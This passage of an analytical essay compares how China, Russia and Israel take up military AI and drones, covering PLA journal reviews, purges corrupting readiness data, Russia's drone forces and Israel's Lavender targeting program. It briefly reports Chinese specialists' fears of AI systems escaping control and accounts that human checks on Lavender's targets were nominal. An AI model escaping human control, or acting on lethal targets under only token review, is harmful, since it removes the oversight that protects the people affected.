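Chinese specialists have many of the same worries about AI as American ones. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, focusing on the 59 that discussed obstacles. The specialists who wrote them worried that AI systems were unreliable, hard to explain and easy to deceive. Most of the specialists it cites thought that emerging technologies could make crises less stable, and some feared that losing control of an AI system could escalate a conflict. They also complained about data, because China has not fought a war in over four decades,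 its services struggle to share information, and some military data, according to experts at a naval academy, existed only on paper.

More recent writers seem less worried about escalation. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed over 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and found plenty about poor data, enemy deception and officers who don't understand AI, but little about escalation or AI systems escaping control. Chinese officers may have become more confident, or censorship may have tightened. The difference could also come from the samples. Bresnick selected articles about obstacles, and only 20 of his 59 had authors affiliated with the PLA, whereas Wang and colleagues used journals with PLA ties.

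Doubts that PLA experts express in journals slow automation only if they change what the army does. Party control may slow the PLA more than those doubts do. The China specialist Larry Wortzel told The Washington Times (2025) that making commanders share authority with political commissars could hinder rapid decisions with AI.

Purges may also spoil the information that the software needs. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to report that his unit is ready for war when it isn't. Lim found well over a hundred articles that discuss both AI and the honest reporting of data, but none that connects false reports to the purges. He notes that this may be only because nobody can publish the connection.

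Lim also distinguishes software that relies on officers' reports from software that relies on sensors. False readiness reports would mislead a program that plans an invasion, but would do little harm to one that recognises ships in satellite images. Political control could therefore do more damage to AI that advises headquarters than to AI that finds targets, so China may adopt advisory software as quickly as the United States but get less from it.

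### Russia: orders from the top

Russia also concentrates military authority at the top, and its president faced an armed revolt during the war in Ukraine. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a private army that had fought for Russia, seized a military headquarters and marched towards Moscow before turning back. A few days later, the head of the National Guard, an internal force separate from the army, said his troops would receive heavy weapons, a typical coup-proofing measure because it strengthens a rival to the army.

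The revolt did not stop Russia from spreading drones through its forces and later creating a large drone branch. This is some evidence that a threatened autocrat will arm soldiers he has reason to fear when he needs them at the front. But most of the troops are far from Moscow and people steer most of the drones, so Russia has not had to choose between security at home and large numbers of autonomous weapons.

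Central command both delayed and accelerated the Russian army's adoption of small drones. Volunteers and donors supplied many of the early ones, and a commander who didn't value them could send their operators to fight as infantry. In September 2024 two well-known drone operators, Sergei Gritsai and Dmitry Lysakovsky, died in an infantry assault near Pokrovsk after their commander had broken up their unit. They had recorded a video blaming him. The operators had no independent legislature or court to turn to, but military bloggers took up the case and the defence minister ordered an inquiry. In August the ministry had set up Rubikon, an elite drone centre. Leaders at the top can create such a centre quickly, but everyone below has to wait for them to order it.

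### Israel: a democracy that moved fast

Israel is the best counterexample to the claim that democracies delegate less. It was among the first countries to develop military drones, along with the United States. *How to become a first mover* attributes that lead to security threats and technical capacity. It concludes that existing weapons and the interests around them slowed drone development but could not stop it.

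Israel's military adopted AI targeting aids just as readily. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the armed forces, said in 2023 that his officers had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a system first used in 2021 produced 100 a day. After Hamas killed about 1,200 people in October 2023, the military relied on such tools much more heavily. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published accounts from six intelligence officers, who said the Lavender program had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong and an officer might spend 20 seconds checking one before approving a strike.

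At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At half an hour each, the work would take 18,500 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work. If the officers' accounts are accurate, the military had in practice delegated much of the choice of targets to Lavender, though a person still formally approved each one. The military denied this, describing Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and saying that analysts had to verify every target independently.

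Israel wanted to find more targets faster, in a war that most of its voters supported. It was not trying to keep up with a rival's automation, since Hamas had nothing comparable. The tools also didn't threaten any powerful community within the military, because intelligence officers built and ran them and pilots still flew the aircraft. Israel therefore fits the prediction that services resist machines that replace respected people but accept software that speeds up their work.

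The case also shows that electoral pressure does less to protect people who cannot vote. Israeli voters could punish a government for losing soldiers, but the people Lavender misidentified in Gaza had no vote in Israel. A free press did reveal how officers used the program, but only six months into the war.

### Comparing the brakes

Differences among democracies and among autocracies may matter as much as the difference between the two. A personal dictator who fears every officer will probably keep decisions to himself, while a ruling party can divide control between commanders and commissars. Generals who govern directly have less reason to fear being overruled by politicians, so their services may be better able to defend the roles they favour. But they still respond to enemies. Myanmar's ruling generals expanded their drone forces after rebels used cheap drones against them in 2023. Among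 democracies, Germany's parliament delayed a weapon that France's government adopted.

| Brake | Form in a democracy | Form in an autocracy | Likely effect on delegation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service culture | Officers defend their roles through promotions, budgets and friends in the legislature | Officers have similar interests but fewer places to appeal | Slows machines that replace respected roles, with little effect on software that advises | Moderate for the United States, weak elsewhere |
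| Control of money | Legislatures and buying rules delay projects | Leaders can order projects quickly, but false reports may waste the money | Slows automation of every kind in democracies; unclear in autocracies | Moderate for the United States, weak for autocracies |
| Law and blame | Lawyers, inquiries and the press | Officers have more to fear from the ruler than from a court | Modest narrowing in democracies; unclear in autocracies | Weak |
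| Public opinion | Voters oppose autonomous weapons but want fewer casualties | People may hold similar views, but rulers can ignore them more easily | Favours remote control, and resists delegation less when the threat grows | Moderate on opinions, weak on their effect |
| Leaders' wish for control | Presidents and ministers want to approve or stop attacks | Rulers centralise command, sometimes with commissars | Slows weapons that act out of contact, and favours software that helps headquarters | Weak |
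| Fear of a coup | Largely absent in established democracies | Strongest where rulers distrust their officers | Could speed delegation in trusted units and slow it in the regular army | Very weak |

The last column has the largest gaps for the countries where the answer matters most. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. Secrecy also distorts the comparison, because democracies look restrained when they publish their rules and reckless when their journalists expose what their militaries do. Six officers described Lavender to a magazine, but China or Russia might have used an equivalent for years without any officer doing so.
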